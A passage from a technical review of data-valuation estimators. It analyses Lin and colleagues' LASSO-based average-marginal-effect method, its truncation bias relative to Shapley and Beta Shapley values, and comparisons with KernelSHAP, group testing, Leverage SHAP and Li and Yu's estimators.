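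The pseudocode in Lin and colleagues' paper omits √v from the features. The coefficients are then AME/v, which gives the same ranking, but they must be multiplied by v instead of √v to recover the AME. *Data Valuation by Fusing Global and Local Statistical Information* (2024) includes √v but describes the coefficients as Shapley values, which is accurate only after multiplying them by √v, and only if P makes the AME close to the Shapley value.

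### LASSO and the number of training runs

The proof assumes unlimited data. With fewer models than points, an ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect fits, so the scores alone cannot determine the coefficients. Lin and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that only k of the N points have a non-zero AME, where k is far smaller than N. They expect this when a few corrupted examples cause a wrong prediction, or when an unusual test image depends on a few similar training images.

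LASSO is a regression that favours such solutions. It minimizes

(1/M) · Σₘ (yₘ − Σᵢ βᵢXₘᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ |βᵢ|,

where m numbers the models and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With these uncorrelated features and unlimited data, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than that to exactly zero. If λ = 0.04 in the example, the coefficients of a and b fall from 0.14 to 0.12, so their estimated AME is 0.30 instead of 0.35. More models allow a smaller λ, which reduces this bias.

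The error bound comes from *Regularization and the small-ball method I* (Lecué and Mendelson, 2016). Their theorem requires features that are uncorrelated, have unit variance and rarely take extreme values. The outcome may depend on the features in any way, as long as the prediction error is not too heavy-tailed. Bounded features and scores between 0 and 1 meet these conditions.

Lin and colleagues conclude that if M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), some λ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

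‖β̂ − AME/√v‖₂ ≤ C · √(k log N / M).

The left side is the total error, the square root of the summed squared errors of all N coefficients. C depends on δ and the range of the features, but not on N or k. Multiplying the coefficients by √v also multiplies the error by √v, so a total error of ε in the AMEs requires training M = C² · v · k log N / ε² models. For a fixed P and ε, the number of training runs is therefore O(k log N).

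This result needs fewer runs for two separate reasons. One is that the method uses every model for every point, which doesn't require sparsity. The average of Xᵢy over the M models estimates AME/√v for each point without any regression. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of this estimate is at most 1/M per point, or N/M for all points. The number of runs needed for a fixed total error is therefore proportional to N, compared with N² log N in the bound of Jia and colleagues for permutation sampling.

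LASSO provides the rest of the saving by setting the estimates for most of the useless points to zero, so that their small errors do not add up. It also estimates all the points jointly, so it can attribute the effect of b to b, whereas a separate estimate for a treats that effect as noise. Lin and colleagues tested LASSO on deliberately corrupted training sets against a method that estimates each point separately from a difference between average scores. When both methods found the same share of the corrupted examples, LASSO had fewer false alarms in seven of eight settings. In the most extreme case, 98 per cent of LASSO's selections were correct, against 6 per cent for the separate estimates.

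The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but its value depends on constants that are unknown in practice. Lin and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the regression on some of the models and tests its predictions on the rest. To find corrupted examples, they take the largest λ whose error is within one standard deviation of the lowest error, which selects fewer points. The theorem does not cover a λ chosen by cross-validation.

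### A budget for 50,000 points

The constant C is also unknown, so Lin and colleagues use the formula M = c · k · log₂N and find c by experiment. For one CIFAR-10 test with N = 50,000, k = 50 and c = 16, it gives

M = 16 · 50 · 15.61 ≈ 12,500 training runs.

A single untruncated permutation takes 50,000 runs and gives one marginal contribution per point. The 12,500 models include each point about 6,250 times and exclude it about as often. Doubling the number of points adds only 800 runs if k and c stay the same.

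The advantage over truncated permutations is smaller when measured by training time. The sets contain half the data on average, so if training time is proportional to the number of points, the budget takes as long as 6,250 trainings on the full dataset. Four permutations that each stop after the first quarter of the points would take about the same time. But they would measure only 50,000 marginal contributions in total, an average of one per point, and none would involve sets with more than a quarter of the data.

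The formula depends on k. Lin and colleagues knew k because they had corrupted the 50 images themselves, but someone investigating an unexplained prediction has to guess it. With 50,000 points and c = 16, the budget stays below N only if k is less than about 200.

### Bounded features and the range of p

The features grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.001, the feature of an included point is 1,000/√v, so a few models trained on tiny sets could dominate the regression. The error bound also requires bounded features. Lin and colleagues therefore describe a second design that moves the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) from the features to the sampling:

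Xᵢ = √v · (rᵢ − p), with p drawn from the density f(p)/(v · p(1 − p)),

where f is the density of P. An included point has the feature √v(1 − p) and an excluded one −√v · p, so no feature is larger than √v in size. E[Xᵢy] for a given p is now √v · p(1 − p) · e(i, p). Averaging over the new density cancels p(1 − p) and again gives AME/√v.

The features and the sampling must match. If someone draws p uniformly and regresses on rᵢ − p to estimate the Shapley value, the regression will, after rescaling, estimate the Beta(2, 2) Shapley value instead, which gives less weight to the smallest and largest sets than the Shapley value does. This happens because the uniform distribution is the resampled version of Beta(2, 2), whose density is 6p(1 − p), with v = 6.

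Both designs need a finite v, as Li and Yu also state. But v is infinite when p is uniform on the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the estimator cannot target the Shapley value exactly. Lin and colleagues instead draw p between ε and 1 − ε, which introduces a truncation error. In their tests of Shapley estimation, the bounded features did slightly better than the original ones.

For Beta Shapley, v equals (α + β − 2)(α + β − 1)/((α − 1)(β − 1)), which is finite only if both parameters are greater than 1. Lin and colleagues say that Kwon and Zou consider this setting, but each of the five parameter pairs in Kwon and Zou's experiments includes a 1. The O(k log N) result therefore doesn't apply to Beta(16, 1) or Beta(4, 1), the pairs that Kwon and Zou found best for detecting wrong labels. It would apply to Beta(16, 1.1), but v is then about 162, compared with 5.2 for the grid from 0.2 to 0.8.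 The number of models in the bound is proportional to C² · v, so the bound is much weaker when a parameter is close to 1.

### Reusing models and fine-tuning

The random sets do not depend on the prediction being explained, so one can train the M models once, save them, and reuse them to explain any number of predictions. Each new prediction takes one forward pass through every model and one LASSO fit. For ImageNet, a large image collection, Lin and colleagues ran 40 test images through 739 saved models in about 22 minutes on a single graphics processor.

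To save training time, they also tried warm starts. They took the model trained on all the data and fine-tuned it briefly on S, usually for about as many steps as one pass through the full dataset. In their CIFAR-10 test, this took 7.9 seconds per model, compared with 108.5 seconds for training from scratch. At those speeds, 12,500 runs on one machine would take 27 hours instead of 16 days.

With fine-tuning, the original model has already learned from every point, so U(S) measures how much of that learning remains after further training on S. A few of the responsible examples are often enough to preserve a prediction, so S has to omit nearly all of them to change it. Lin and colleagues therefore capped p at 0.5 and added values as low as 0.01. These choices raise v from 5.2 to about 22, and the feature value for an included point ranges from 0.4 at p = 0.5 to 21 at p = 0.01.

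Scores from fine-tuning are also noisier, which can offset part of the time saved. In a test with 20 corrupted images, training from scratch with c = 8 found 59 per cent of them, while fine-tuning with c = 8 found less than 1 per cent. Fine-tuning needed c = 48 to find 65 per cent. Training six times as many models, each in one fourteenth of the time, reduces the total time by a factor of only about 2.3.

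### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

LASSO can give a useless point a positive coefficient by chance. To choose a cutoff, Lin and colleagues adapt a method from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that have no real connection with the outcome. The method requires the exact distribution of the inputs but no model of how the outcome depends on them. It suits the AME because the experimenter generates the inputs with coin flips and so knows their distribution.

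For each training point, the method adds a knockoff, a dummy variable from a second coin flip with the same p. The knockoff has no influence on the training set, so any coefficient it receives is due to chance. Lin and colleagues then compute

Wᵢ = max(β̂ᵢ, 0) − max(β̃ᵢ, 0),

where β̃ᵢ is the coefficient of the knockoff. For a useless point, positive and negative values of W are equally likely. The number of points with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless points lie above t. If 40 points have W of at least 0.05 and two have W of at most −0.05, about 5 per cent of the 40 are probably false discoveries. The method picks the smallest cutoff at which this estimated share is at most a chosen limit q.

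The guarantee is weaker than a direct limit on the false discovery rate, because it adds 1/q to the number of selected points before computing the share that are false. With q = 0.1, ten selections of which two are false count as 2/20, which meets the limit although a fifth of the selections are wrong. The formula in Lin and colleagues' paper has the number of correct selections in the numerator, but this must be a misprint, since Candès and colleagues count the false ones. In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues set q to zero, which keeps only points whose W exceeds the absolute value of every negative W. This rule is strict, but the guarantee is then empty, because 1/q is infinite and the computed share is zero whatever the method selects.

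The guarantee also assumes that a useless point has no effect on the score in any set. A point that helps in some sets and does equal harm in others has an AME of zero but does not meet this condition.

### Grouped data

Training data often come in natural groups, such as one user's reviews or one website's images. The simplest way to use these groups is to make each one a player, so that N is the number of groups. Lin and colleagues also developed a two-level design that first finds the influential groups and then the influential members within them.

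The design includes each group with probability p₁, then each member of an included group with probability p₂. A first LASSO estimates the effects of the groups. A second keeps all the group features and adds one feature for each member of the groups that the first selected:

- 1/(p₁p₂) if S contains the member,
- −1/(p₁(1 − p₂)) if S contains its group but not the member,
- 0 if S does not contain its group.

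The member's feature has mean zero whether or not its group is present, so it is uncorrelated with the group's feature. Both regressions use the same trained models.

Lin and colleagues tested the two-level method on book reviews by 307,159 Amazon users, divided into 308 groups by the date of each user's first review. They corrupted the reviews of 15 users in two of the groups. With 1,588 models, the method found about 60 per cent of these users with almost no false alarms, while a single regression on all users found none. Constructing the features and fitting the regressions took 49 seconds instead of 741. Both gains depend on the corrupted users being concentrated in a few groups. If they were spread over most of the 308 groups, the second regression would again have to include nearly every user.

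## How close does the average marginal effect come to the Shapley value?

The AME equals the Shapley value when the inclusion probability p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but Lin and colleagues' sparse regression cannot use that distribution. They use a nearby one instead, which biases the estimates. Extra training runs do not remove this bias. The size of the bias depends on how far the distribution is from uniform and on how the score responds to very small and very large training sets.

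### Why the fast rate fails at the Shapley value

The number of training runs in the LASSO guarantee is proportional to v, which for a uniform p is

v = ∫₀¹ 1/(p(1 − p)) dp = ∫₀¹ (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) dp,

and both parts of the integral are infinite. The regression coefficients equal AME/√v, so they would all be zero. Switching to the bounded features does not help, because that design draws p from a density proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and no such density exists on the whole interval.

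The problem arises because some inclusions are very rare. At p = 0.0001, a given point enters one training set in 10,000, so the regression would have to estimate the point's effect from very few runs and give each of them a very large weight.

If p is uniform between ε and 1 − ε instead, for some small ε, then

v = 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is finite and grows slowly as ε shrinks.

### How far truncation can move a value

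The bound on the bias comes from comparing two probabilities. Let Q(S) be the probability that player i joins the set S when p is uniform on the whole interval, and P(S) the probability when p has some other density f. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of i under Q, and the AME is the average under P. For a set of size s,

P(S) = ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)^(N − 1 − s) f(p) dp,

and Q(S) is the same integral with f = 1. The ratio P(S)/Q(S) is therefore a weighted average of f, and it cannot exceed the highest value of f. For the truncated uniform distribution, that value is 1/(1 − 2ε). No set becomes more likely by more than a factor of 1 + Δ, where Δ = 2ε/(1 − 2ε), and Δ is at most 4ε if ε is at most a quarter. Some sets become much less likely, above all the empty set and the set of all other players.

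Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, so each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. The sets that become more likely gain at most Δ in total probability, and the other sets lose the same amount. Each value therefore changes by at most 2Δ, which is at most 8ε.

This limit applies to each value separately. If all N values were off by 8ε, the total error, measured by the L2 norm, would be 8ε√N. With 50,000 points and ε = 0.01, that is about 18, which is too large to be useful when the scores never exceed one.

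Lin and colleagues get a better bound for monotone utilities, where adding a player never lowers the score. All marginal contributions are then non-negative, and the Shapley values are non-negative and add up to at most one. The argument has three steps:

1. If truncation raises a value, it raises it by at most Δ times the Shapley value. The squares of these errors add up to at most Δ².
2. If truncation lowers a value, it lowers it by at most 2Δ. It also lowers it by no more than the Shapley value itself, because the AME cannot be negative. The squared error is therefore at most 2Δ times the Shapley value, and these errors add up to at most 2Δ.
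3. The total error is at most √(Δ² + 2Δ), which is at most Δ + √(2Δ) and hence at most 4ε + 2√(2ε).

Neither N nor k appears in this bound, so the bias does not get worse on larger datasets.

### The price of a small ε

| ε | Bound on total error (monotone utility) | Bound on any single error | v | Largest 1/p feature | Largest bounded feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
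| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 9.4 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 13.8 | 270 | 3.7 |
| 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.0024 | 16.2 | 830 | 4.0 |

The usage example in the paper's code, *lazycal/ame*, sets ε to 0.01, where the bound on the total error is 0.32. That is a weak guarantee for values that add up to at most one. If 50 points share a total of one equally, each has a value of 0.02, and estimating zero for every point would give a total error of only 0.14.

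The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of ε, so reducing it from 0.32 to 0.05 requires an ε about 33 times smaller. At that ε, the largest of the original features, which divide by p or 1 − p, reaches about 830. The bounded features barely grow, so a small ε is much more practical with them.

However, a smaller ε puts more of the bounded design's runs at extreme values of p. The design makes the log-odds of inclusion, ln(p/(1 − p)), uniform over a range that widens at both ends as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, 24 per cent of the runs have a p between 0.1 and 0.5, the range in which the score changed in the corrupted CIFAR-10 data. With ε = 0.0003, only 14 per cent do, and 43 per cent have a p below 0.01 or above 0.99.

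### What the bias looks like in particular games

The bounds describe the worst case. In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b, the expected contribution of a is 0.6 − 0.5p. Truncating the range of p equally at both ends leaves its mean at 0.5, so the AME still equals the Shapley value of 0.35.

Lin and colleagues' simulated test uses a game whose score is 1 if at least two of three particular points are present, and 0 otherwise. Each of these points changes the score only when exactly one of the other two is present, so its expected contribution is 2p(1 − p) and its Shapley value is 1/3. With ε = 0.01, its AME is 0.340. The total error over the three points is 0.011, far below the bound of 0.32.

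Truncation causes larger errors when many points can replace each other. Suppose a dataset contains 126 exact duplicates, any one of which raises the score from 0 to 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/126, or 0.0079. A duplicate raises the score only when it joins a set that contains none of the others, which happens mostly at the very small values of p that truncation removes. With ε = 0.01, the AME of each duplicate is 0.0023. The total error is 0.063, a fifth of the bound, but each duplicate's AME is 71 per cent below its Shapley value. If the number of duplicates grows in proportion to 1/ε, the total error shrinks only with the square root of ε, so a better proof could improve the constant in the bound but not its square-root dependence on ε.

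The grid of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 used in most of the experiments is a much rougher approximation, although Lin and colleagues call it a discretized uniform distribution in their conference slides. In the game with three influential points, the grid gives each of them 0.4 instead of 0.333, a total error of 0.115. The 126 duplicates get almost nothing, because even at p = 0.2 a training set almost always contains several of them. Scores from the grid can be good for finding corrupted examples, but they should not be read as Shapley values.

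### Sparsity

The O(k log N) number of training runs depends on sparsity, but the truncation bound does not. *Data Valuation by Fusing Global and Local Statistical Information* points out that LASSO's penalty amounts to a Laplace prior on the values. Under this prior, most values are likely to be close to zero.

Few real datasets have exactly k points with non-zero values, so Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to approximate sparsity. They measure the departure from sparsity by σₖ, the sum of the absolute values of all points except the k largest. For a given k, the theorem's error bound levels off at about σₖ/√k times an unknown constant.

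For example, suppose 50 of 50,000 points share a total value of 0.7, and the rest share 0.3. Then σ₅₀ is 0.3, and the floor is about 0.042 times the constant. This could be a serious limitation, because the L2 norm of the 50 large values is only 0.099. But the floor applies to the guarantee, and the actual error may be smaller. Setting all 49,950 small values to zero would cause an error of only 0.0013, because they are so evenly spread. Applying the theorem with a larger k would lower the floor in this example but require more runs.

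The rate also understates how the number of runs grows with k, because it assumes a fixed total error. If k points share a total of one equally, their L2 norm is 1/√k, so an error of 0.1 is a fifth of the norm for k = 4 but as large as the norm for k = 100, which makes the estimate useless. To keep the error at a fixed percentage of the norm, the permitted error has to shrink in proportion to 1/√k. The number of runs in the bound is inversely proportional to the square of the permitted error, so it then grows at least as fast as k² log N.

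Lin and colleagues' own results raise doubts about sparsity for ordinary predictions. They tried to explain 39 uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test images, and LASSO had not converged after an hour on four correctly classified ones. They suggest that these predictions may have no sparse explanation. They also retrained the model six times without the images that the method had selected. The average confidence fell, but the predicted labels often stayed the same, which they attribute to general support from the many other images of the class. One would expect this if many small values made up a large part of the prediction.

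### Monotone and bounded scores

The bound on the total error needs monotonicity to keep the values non-negative, as the proof above requires, and to ensure that the AME is sparse whenever the Shapley value is. Under a monotone utility, a Shapley value of zero means that the point never changes the score, so its AME is zero too. Without monotonicity, a point can raise the score of some sets and lower that of others so that its Shapley value is zero but its truncated AME is not. Lin and colleagues must then separately assume that the AME is sparse, and their guarantee covers only the largest single error.

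Test accuracy is often not monotone, and people who look for bad data rely on this. Kwon and Zou found mislabelled images in CIFAR-100 with negative Beta(16, 1) values. If the utility were monotone, these values could be negative only through sampling error, because all of the weights are positive.

Lin and colleagues partly avoid the problem in their experiments on corrupted data by scoring the wrong label the attacker wants. Corrupted examples then raise the score, but clean examples may lower it. Lin and colleagues call points with a negative AME "opponents". The bound of 8ε is therefore safer for most real training sets. At ε = 0.01 it allows an error of 0.08, which is four times the value of each contributor when 50 contribute equally.

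The requirement that scores lie between 0 and 1 is easier to meet. Accuracies and predicted probabilities are already in this range. But for regression, Kwon and Zou suggest the negative mean squared error as a utility, which has no lower limit. If the utility is monotone, every score lies between the scores of the empty set and the full set, so one can rescale by the difference between those two scores. The error bound is then multiplied by the same factor. If the utility is not monotone, a single badly trained model can score far below all the others, so the range is hard to know in advance.

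### The unknown penalty

The theorem does not give the penalty λ that achieves the guaranteed error, so Lin and colleagues again choose λ by cross-validation. For Shapley estimation, they take the λ with the lowest prediction error, not the larger one they use to find corrupted examples. They leave the gap between the theorem and this practice to future work, and mention weaker error bounds for which the right λ is known.

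The choice of λ affects the estimated values directly, because a shift of λ/2 in a large coefficient moves the estimate by √v · λ/2. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the estimate moves by 0.015 per value, more than twice the truncation bias of 0.0066 in the game with three influential points. Lowering ε may therefore achieve little without training enough models to allow a smaller λ.

### A Beta distribution instead of truncation

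Lin and colleagues also analyse a smooth alternative, Beta(1 + ε, 1 + ε), whose density is almost flat but falls to zero at both ends. This alternative requires the bounded features because p can still come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. They prove that Δ is at most (1 + 1/ε)^(2ε) − 1. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.097, and the total error under a monotone utility is at most 0.54.

This bound is much looser than necessary. As shown above, 1 + Δ need not exceed the density's maximum, so for this distribution Δ can be taken as about 0.006, and the total error is at most 0.12. For the same ε, the Beta distribution therefore has the smaller bound on the bias.

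The Beta distribution's weakness is that v equals 4 + 2/ε, so it grows much faster than under truncation as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, v is 204, compared with 9.4 under truncation. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.05, the Beta distribution needs a v of about 1,000 even with the tighter bound, while truncation needs about 16.

In the simulated test, Lin and colleagues compared the two distributions with parameters that gave them the same AME, and therefore the same bias. Both worked well, but the truncated uniform distribution did slightly better, possibly because its v is lower. For the game in that test, the beta distribution that matches a truncated uniform distribution with ε = 0.01 is about Beta(1.06, 1.06), which has a v of about 36.

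### Which Beta Shapley values the estimator covers

Beta(16, 1) and Beta(4, 1) also fall outside the guarantee because their v is infinite. For Beta(16, 1), the density of p is 16(1 − p)¹⁵. It falls to zero quickly near p = 1 but stays close to 16 near p = 0, where the integral of 16/p diverges.

Truncation also works here, though only the lower end needs to be truncated. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this. If one draws p from this distribution but rejects values below 0.001, no set becomes more than 1.6 per cent more likely. For scores between 0 and 1, no Beta Shapley value changes by more than about 0.032. v is then about 60, compared with 162 for Beta(16, 1.1). The bound on the total error does not apply unchanged, because Beta Shapley values can add up to more than the full score.

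*Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares* (Li and Yu, 2024) instead uses a regression that doesn't assume sparsity. The number of evaluations grows like N log N if both Beta parameters exceed 1, with at most an extra factor of (log N)² if one or both equal 1. The guarantee therefore covers Beta(16, 1) and Beta(4, 1), but it loses the advantage of depending on k instead of N.

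### Lin and colleagues' Shapley tests

Lin and colleagues tested the estimator on two problems with 1,000 players, small enough that the Shapley values were known or could be estimated closely. They used the bounded features and a truncated uniform p, and plotted the error against the number of utility evaluations but did not list the error values.

The first problem was the simulated game with three influential points, each with a Shapley value of exactly 1/3, and 997 useless ones. The baselines included permutation sampling with and without truncation, KernelSHAP (a regression estimator developed for input features), a variant of KernelSHAP with paired samples, and two methods from Jia and colleagues. One of these two, compressive sensing, also exploits sparsity, and Lin and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing its main setting after the fact, separately for each sample size. They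 ran every method with six random seeds.

The AME estimator's error fell fastest at small sample sizes and remained competitive at large ones. As the theory predicts, a smaller ε gave a lower final error but slower convergence. The game is monotone, exactly sparse and free of training noise, so these results are good evidence only that the method works when its assumptions hold. The game also has little truncation bias, because the three points contribute almost nothing at extreme p.

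For the second problem, they took 1,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, put a white square in the corner of ten of them and labelled those ten as zeros. The utility was the share of test images with the same square that a logistic regression classified as zero. After training on all the data, this share was 65.7 per cent. They used permutation sampling for the reference values, doubling the number of evaluations until the values changed by less than 0.01 in total. This took 2²² evaluations, or about 4,200 permutations.

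| Evaluations on MNIST | AME estimator compared with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Few | Lower error than standard KernelSHAP; about the same as the version that first selects players with LASSO |
| More than 50N (50,000) | Slightly higher error than standard KernelSHAP; the version with LASSO selection gets worse as samples are added |

The version with LASSO selection failed because it dropped one of the ten corrupted images before estimating the values. The AME estimator avoids this failure because it uses the LASSO coefficients as its estimates.

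Lin and colleagues think approximate sparsity probably causes the AME estimator's slightly higher final error. Truncation and the LASSO penalty could also contribute, and the test does not separate the three effects. The reference values also have some error, probably of the same order as the last change, up to about 0.01. Lin and colleagues ran each method only once on MNIST, so a small difference may be partly due to chance.

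They argue that the range above 50N matters little in practice, since nobody would train 50 models per data point. This is reasonable for deep networks, but a small logistic regression trains so quickly that 50,000 runs are feasible.

In a separate comparison on the same data, they gave each method 1,024 evaluations, barely enough for one permutation, and ranked the images by estimated value. The AME estimator, this time with the grid from 0.2 to 0.8, found the corrupted images as well as KernelSHAP with LASSO selection, and both beat the other methods. The grid's bias did not prevent a good ranking here, where ten images had far more influence on the score than the rest.

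## How do the two methods compare with other estimators?

Kwon and Zou's algorithm for Beta Shapley uses two training runs to update the value of one point. Most faster estimators, including the AME regression, use each score to update the values of many players at once. These estimators differ in the value they estimate, what they assume about the utility, and how their error depends on N.

### Group testing and compressive sensing

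Jia and colleagues proposed two faster estimators for the Shapley value in 2019. One of them, group testing, estimates the differences between players' values. It draws a set size s between 1 and N − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(N − s)), then a random set S of that size. For any two players i and j,

φ(i) − φ(j) = 2H · E[U(S) · (rᵢ − rⱼ)],

where rᵢ is 1 if S contains i and 0 if not, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). Each score therefore helps to estimate the difference for every pair of players that S separates. The differences and the known total then determine all the values.

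In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b and a useless c, the six sets of one or two players are equally likely, and 2H is 3. The sets with a but not c score 0.6 and 0.7, and those with c but not a score 0 and 0.6. The difference between the values of a and c is therefore 3 · (0.6 + 0.7 − 0 − 0.6)/6 = 0.35, which is correct.

Jia and colleagues reported that reaching a fixed total error for N points takes on the order of √N (log N)² evaluations. Wang and Jia later corrected the analysis, and Li and Yu cite the new rate as N (log N)². For 50,000 points, ignoring constants, the correction raises the number of evaluations from about 26,000 to about 5.9 million.

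The other estimator, compressive sensing, assumes that all but a few Shapley values are close to the average value. It samples permutations and adds up the players' credits under many patterns of random signs. It then looks for the values that reproduce these sums with the smallest total departure from the average. Under this assumption, the number of permutations needed grows only like log log N. But each permutation still takes N evaluations, so with 50,000 points a single permutation takes 50,000 training runs, four times the AME budget of 12,500. In the AME regression, sparsity directly reduces the number of trained models.

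### KernelSHAP and paired sampling

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for input features in 2017, is a regression like the AME estimator, but with a constraint. It relies on a result of Charnes and colleagues from 1988: the Shapley values are the numbers x₁, …, x_N that minimize

Σ w(S) · (U(S) − U(∅) − Σᵢ∈S xᵢ)²

while adding up to the full set's utility minus U(∅). The outer sum covers every set except the empty and the full one. The weight w(S) is 1/(C(N, s) · s · (N − s)), where C(N, s) is the number of sets of size s.

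In the three-player game, the solution is 0.35, 0.35 and 0, although the fit is off by 0.25 for four of the six sets. As with the AME, the exact solution is correct even when the utility is not a sum of separate effects. But in practice, KernelSHAP solves the regression on a sample of sets, drawn with probability proportional to w(S), and a poor fit then causes sampling error.

The constraint adds information that the AME regression does not use. Li and Yu use the fact that shifting all estimates by the same amount to give them the correct total never increases their total error as estimates of the Shapley values. One could apply the same shift to AME estimates of the Shapley value, but LASSO's zeros would become small non-zero numbers.

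Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling in 2021. For every sampled set, it also evaluates the complement, which contains exactly the players that the set omits. This helps because the Shapley value depends only on the differences between sets and their complements:

φ(i) = Σ [(s − 1)!(N − s)!/N!] · [U(S) − U(complement of S)],

where the sum covers all sets S that contain i. Anything that raises both scores equally has no effect on the value, but it adds noise if the sampled sets are unrelated. In the three-player game, for example, {a} and {b, c} both score 0.6 and cancel out.

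Studies disagree on how much pairing helps. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) describe it as a substantial improvement to KernelSHAP. In Li and Yu's tests with 24 training points, it helped KernelSHAP only occasionally but greatly improved group testing and the AME estimator. Pairing suits the AME only when p and 1 − p are equally likely, as in Lin and colleagues' grid from 0.2 to 0.8. For a lopsided target such as Beta(16, 1), the complement of a typical set is very large and has almost no weight.

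### Leverage scores and unified analyses

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP changes how KernelSHAP draws its sets, sampling them in proportion to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much one row of a regression can influence the fit, and sampling rows by this score is a standard way to solve large regressions approximately. In KernelSHAP's regression, each row is a set, and the leverage score of a set of size s is proportional to 1/C(N, s). Sampling by leverage score therefore amounts to drawing a size uniformly from 1 to N − 1, then a random set of that size. With 100 players, about 20 per cent of KernelSHAP's draws are sets of 1 or 99 players, compared with about 2 per cent for Leverage SHAP.

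For a fixed confidence level, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of N log N + N/ε evaluations to bring the regression's squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. This also bounds the error of the values, but the bound is proportional to that minimum, so it is strong when the utility is nearly a sum of separate effects and weaker when players duplicate each other, as a and b do. In Musco and Witter's experiments with input features, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. They also credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with a unified framework that covers both Leverage SHAP and KernelSHAP and gives KernelSHAP a guarantee for finite samples.

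Several of these estimators are closely related. In *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) write sampling and regression methods in a common form: multiply the scores of random sets by coefficients, average them for each player, and apply a linear transformation. Li and Yu show that three estimators give identical results with paired sampling: an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, Zhang and colleagues' SimSHAP, and one of Li and Yu's own.

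Without pairing, the unbiased KernelSHAP converged much faster than SimSHAP, although their formulas differ only in that KernelSHAP first subtracts U(∅) from every score. If all scores lie between 0.90 and 0.92, the common 0.90 contains no information about any player, but SimSHAP still multiplies it by random coefficients, which adds noise to every estimate.

### Maximum sample reuse and its limit

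Wang and Jia's Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions over all sets with equal weight, which is the AME with p fixed at 1/2. They chose it because its rankings are less sensitive to training noise. It also has a simple estimator, maximum sample reuse, which draws sets with fair coin flips and, for each player i, subtracts the average score of the sets without i from the average score of the sets with i. Every score contributes to the estimate for every player, and on the order of (N/ε²) · log(N/δ) evaluations keep the total error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The corresponding bound for sampling marginal contributions separately for each player is (N²/ε²) · log(N/δ).

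This difference of averages cannot give a Beta Shapley value, whatever distribution the sets come from. For it to do so, the other players in a set would have to follow the value's weights p(s), both when the set contains i and when it does not. Let q be the chance that a drawn set contains a given player. A set S of size s, neither empty nor full, would then need probability q · p(s − 1) for the players it contains and (1 − q) · p(s) for the players it omits. These must be equal, so p(s)/p(s − 1) has to be q/(1 − q) for every such s.

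Only designs with a single fixed inclusion probability meet this condition. For Beta Shapley, the ratio is (β + s − 1)/(α + N − 1 − s), which rises with s. With three players, the Shapley weights of individual sets of size 0, 1 and 2 are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the ratio rises from 1/2 to 2. Lin and colleagues avoid this restriction by dividing by p and 1 − p in the features of the AME regression.

### Estimators for all Beta Shapley values

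Li and Yu's regression without a sparsity assumption, which they call GELS, avoids the restriction in another way. For each player, it estimates a weighted sum of the scores of all sets that contain the player, except the full set. A set of size s has weight p(s − 1) + p(s). This sum differs from the player's value by the same constant for every player, so the sums are enough to rank the players. To find the constant, Li and Yu add a fictitious player who never changes the score. Its value is zero, so its sum equals the constant.

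In the three-player game, c can play this role. Each of the six sets has a weight of 1/2, so the sums are 0.95 for a and 0.6 for c, which again differ by 0.35.

For the Shapley value, the bound for the ranking version lacks the (log N)² factor that appears in the bound for the values themselves. The two versions measure error on different scales, so this difference is less meaningful than it looks.

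OFA, Li and Yu's estimator with separate averages for each set size, removes the factor for the values too. It draws a set size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(N − s)). It also evaluates every set of size 0, 1, N − 1 or N exactly, which takes 2N + 2 evaluations before sampling begins. With 50,000 training points, that is 100,002 runs, eight times the AME budget, and half of them use nearly all the data.

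Li and Yu tested both estimators on small classification problems with 24 training points, where they could calculate the exact values. GELS had lower error than the AME estimator on Beta(2, 2), the only Beta Shapley value in that test that the AME estimator covers. For the Banzhaf value, maximum sample reuse had lower error than GELS but no clear advantage in ranking. In the later tests on real datasets, a version of OFA with sampling tuned to each target did best among twelve estimators, including the AME. It also did best for the Shapley value on simulated games with up to 256 players.

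These results provide little evidence about how the AME performs in the setting for which Lin and colleagues designed it. Li and Yu present the AME as a least-squares regression without LASSO's penalty, and 24 players are too few for much sparsity. Their budgets also went up to 20,000 evaluations per player in the small problems and 2,000 in the simulated games, whereas the AME budget for 50,000 points is a quarter of an evaluation per player.

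### Regression as a correction, and errors at equal budgets

Maximum sample reuse extends to all semivalues if each score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the set's size and on whether the set contains i. Witter and colleagues credit this step to earlier work. The estimates are unbiased but noisy, because their variance depends on the size of the scores. The variance of marginal-contribution sampling depends on the differences in score between neighbouring sets, which are usually much smaller.

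To reduce the noise, Witter and colleagues first fit a simple function f to the sampled scores. The final estimate for each player has two parts:

1. The exact value of the player under f, which is quick to calculate if f is linear or a set of decision trees.
2. An estimate of the player's value under the remainder U − f, from reweighted scores.

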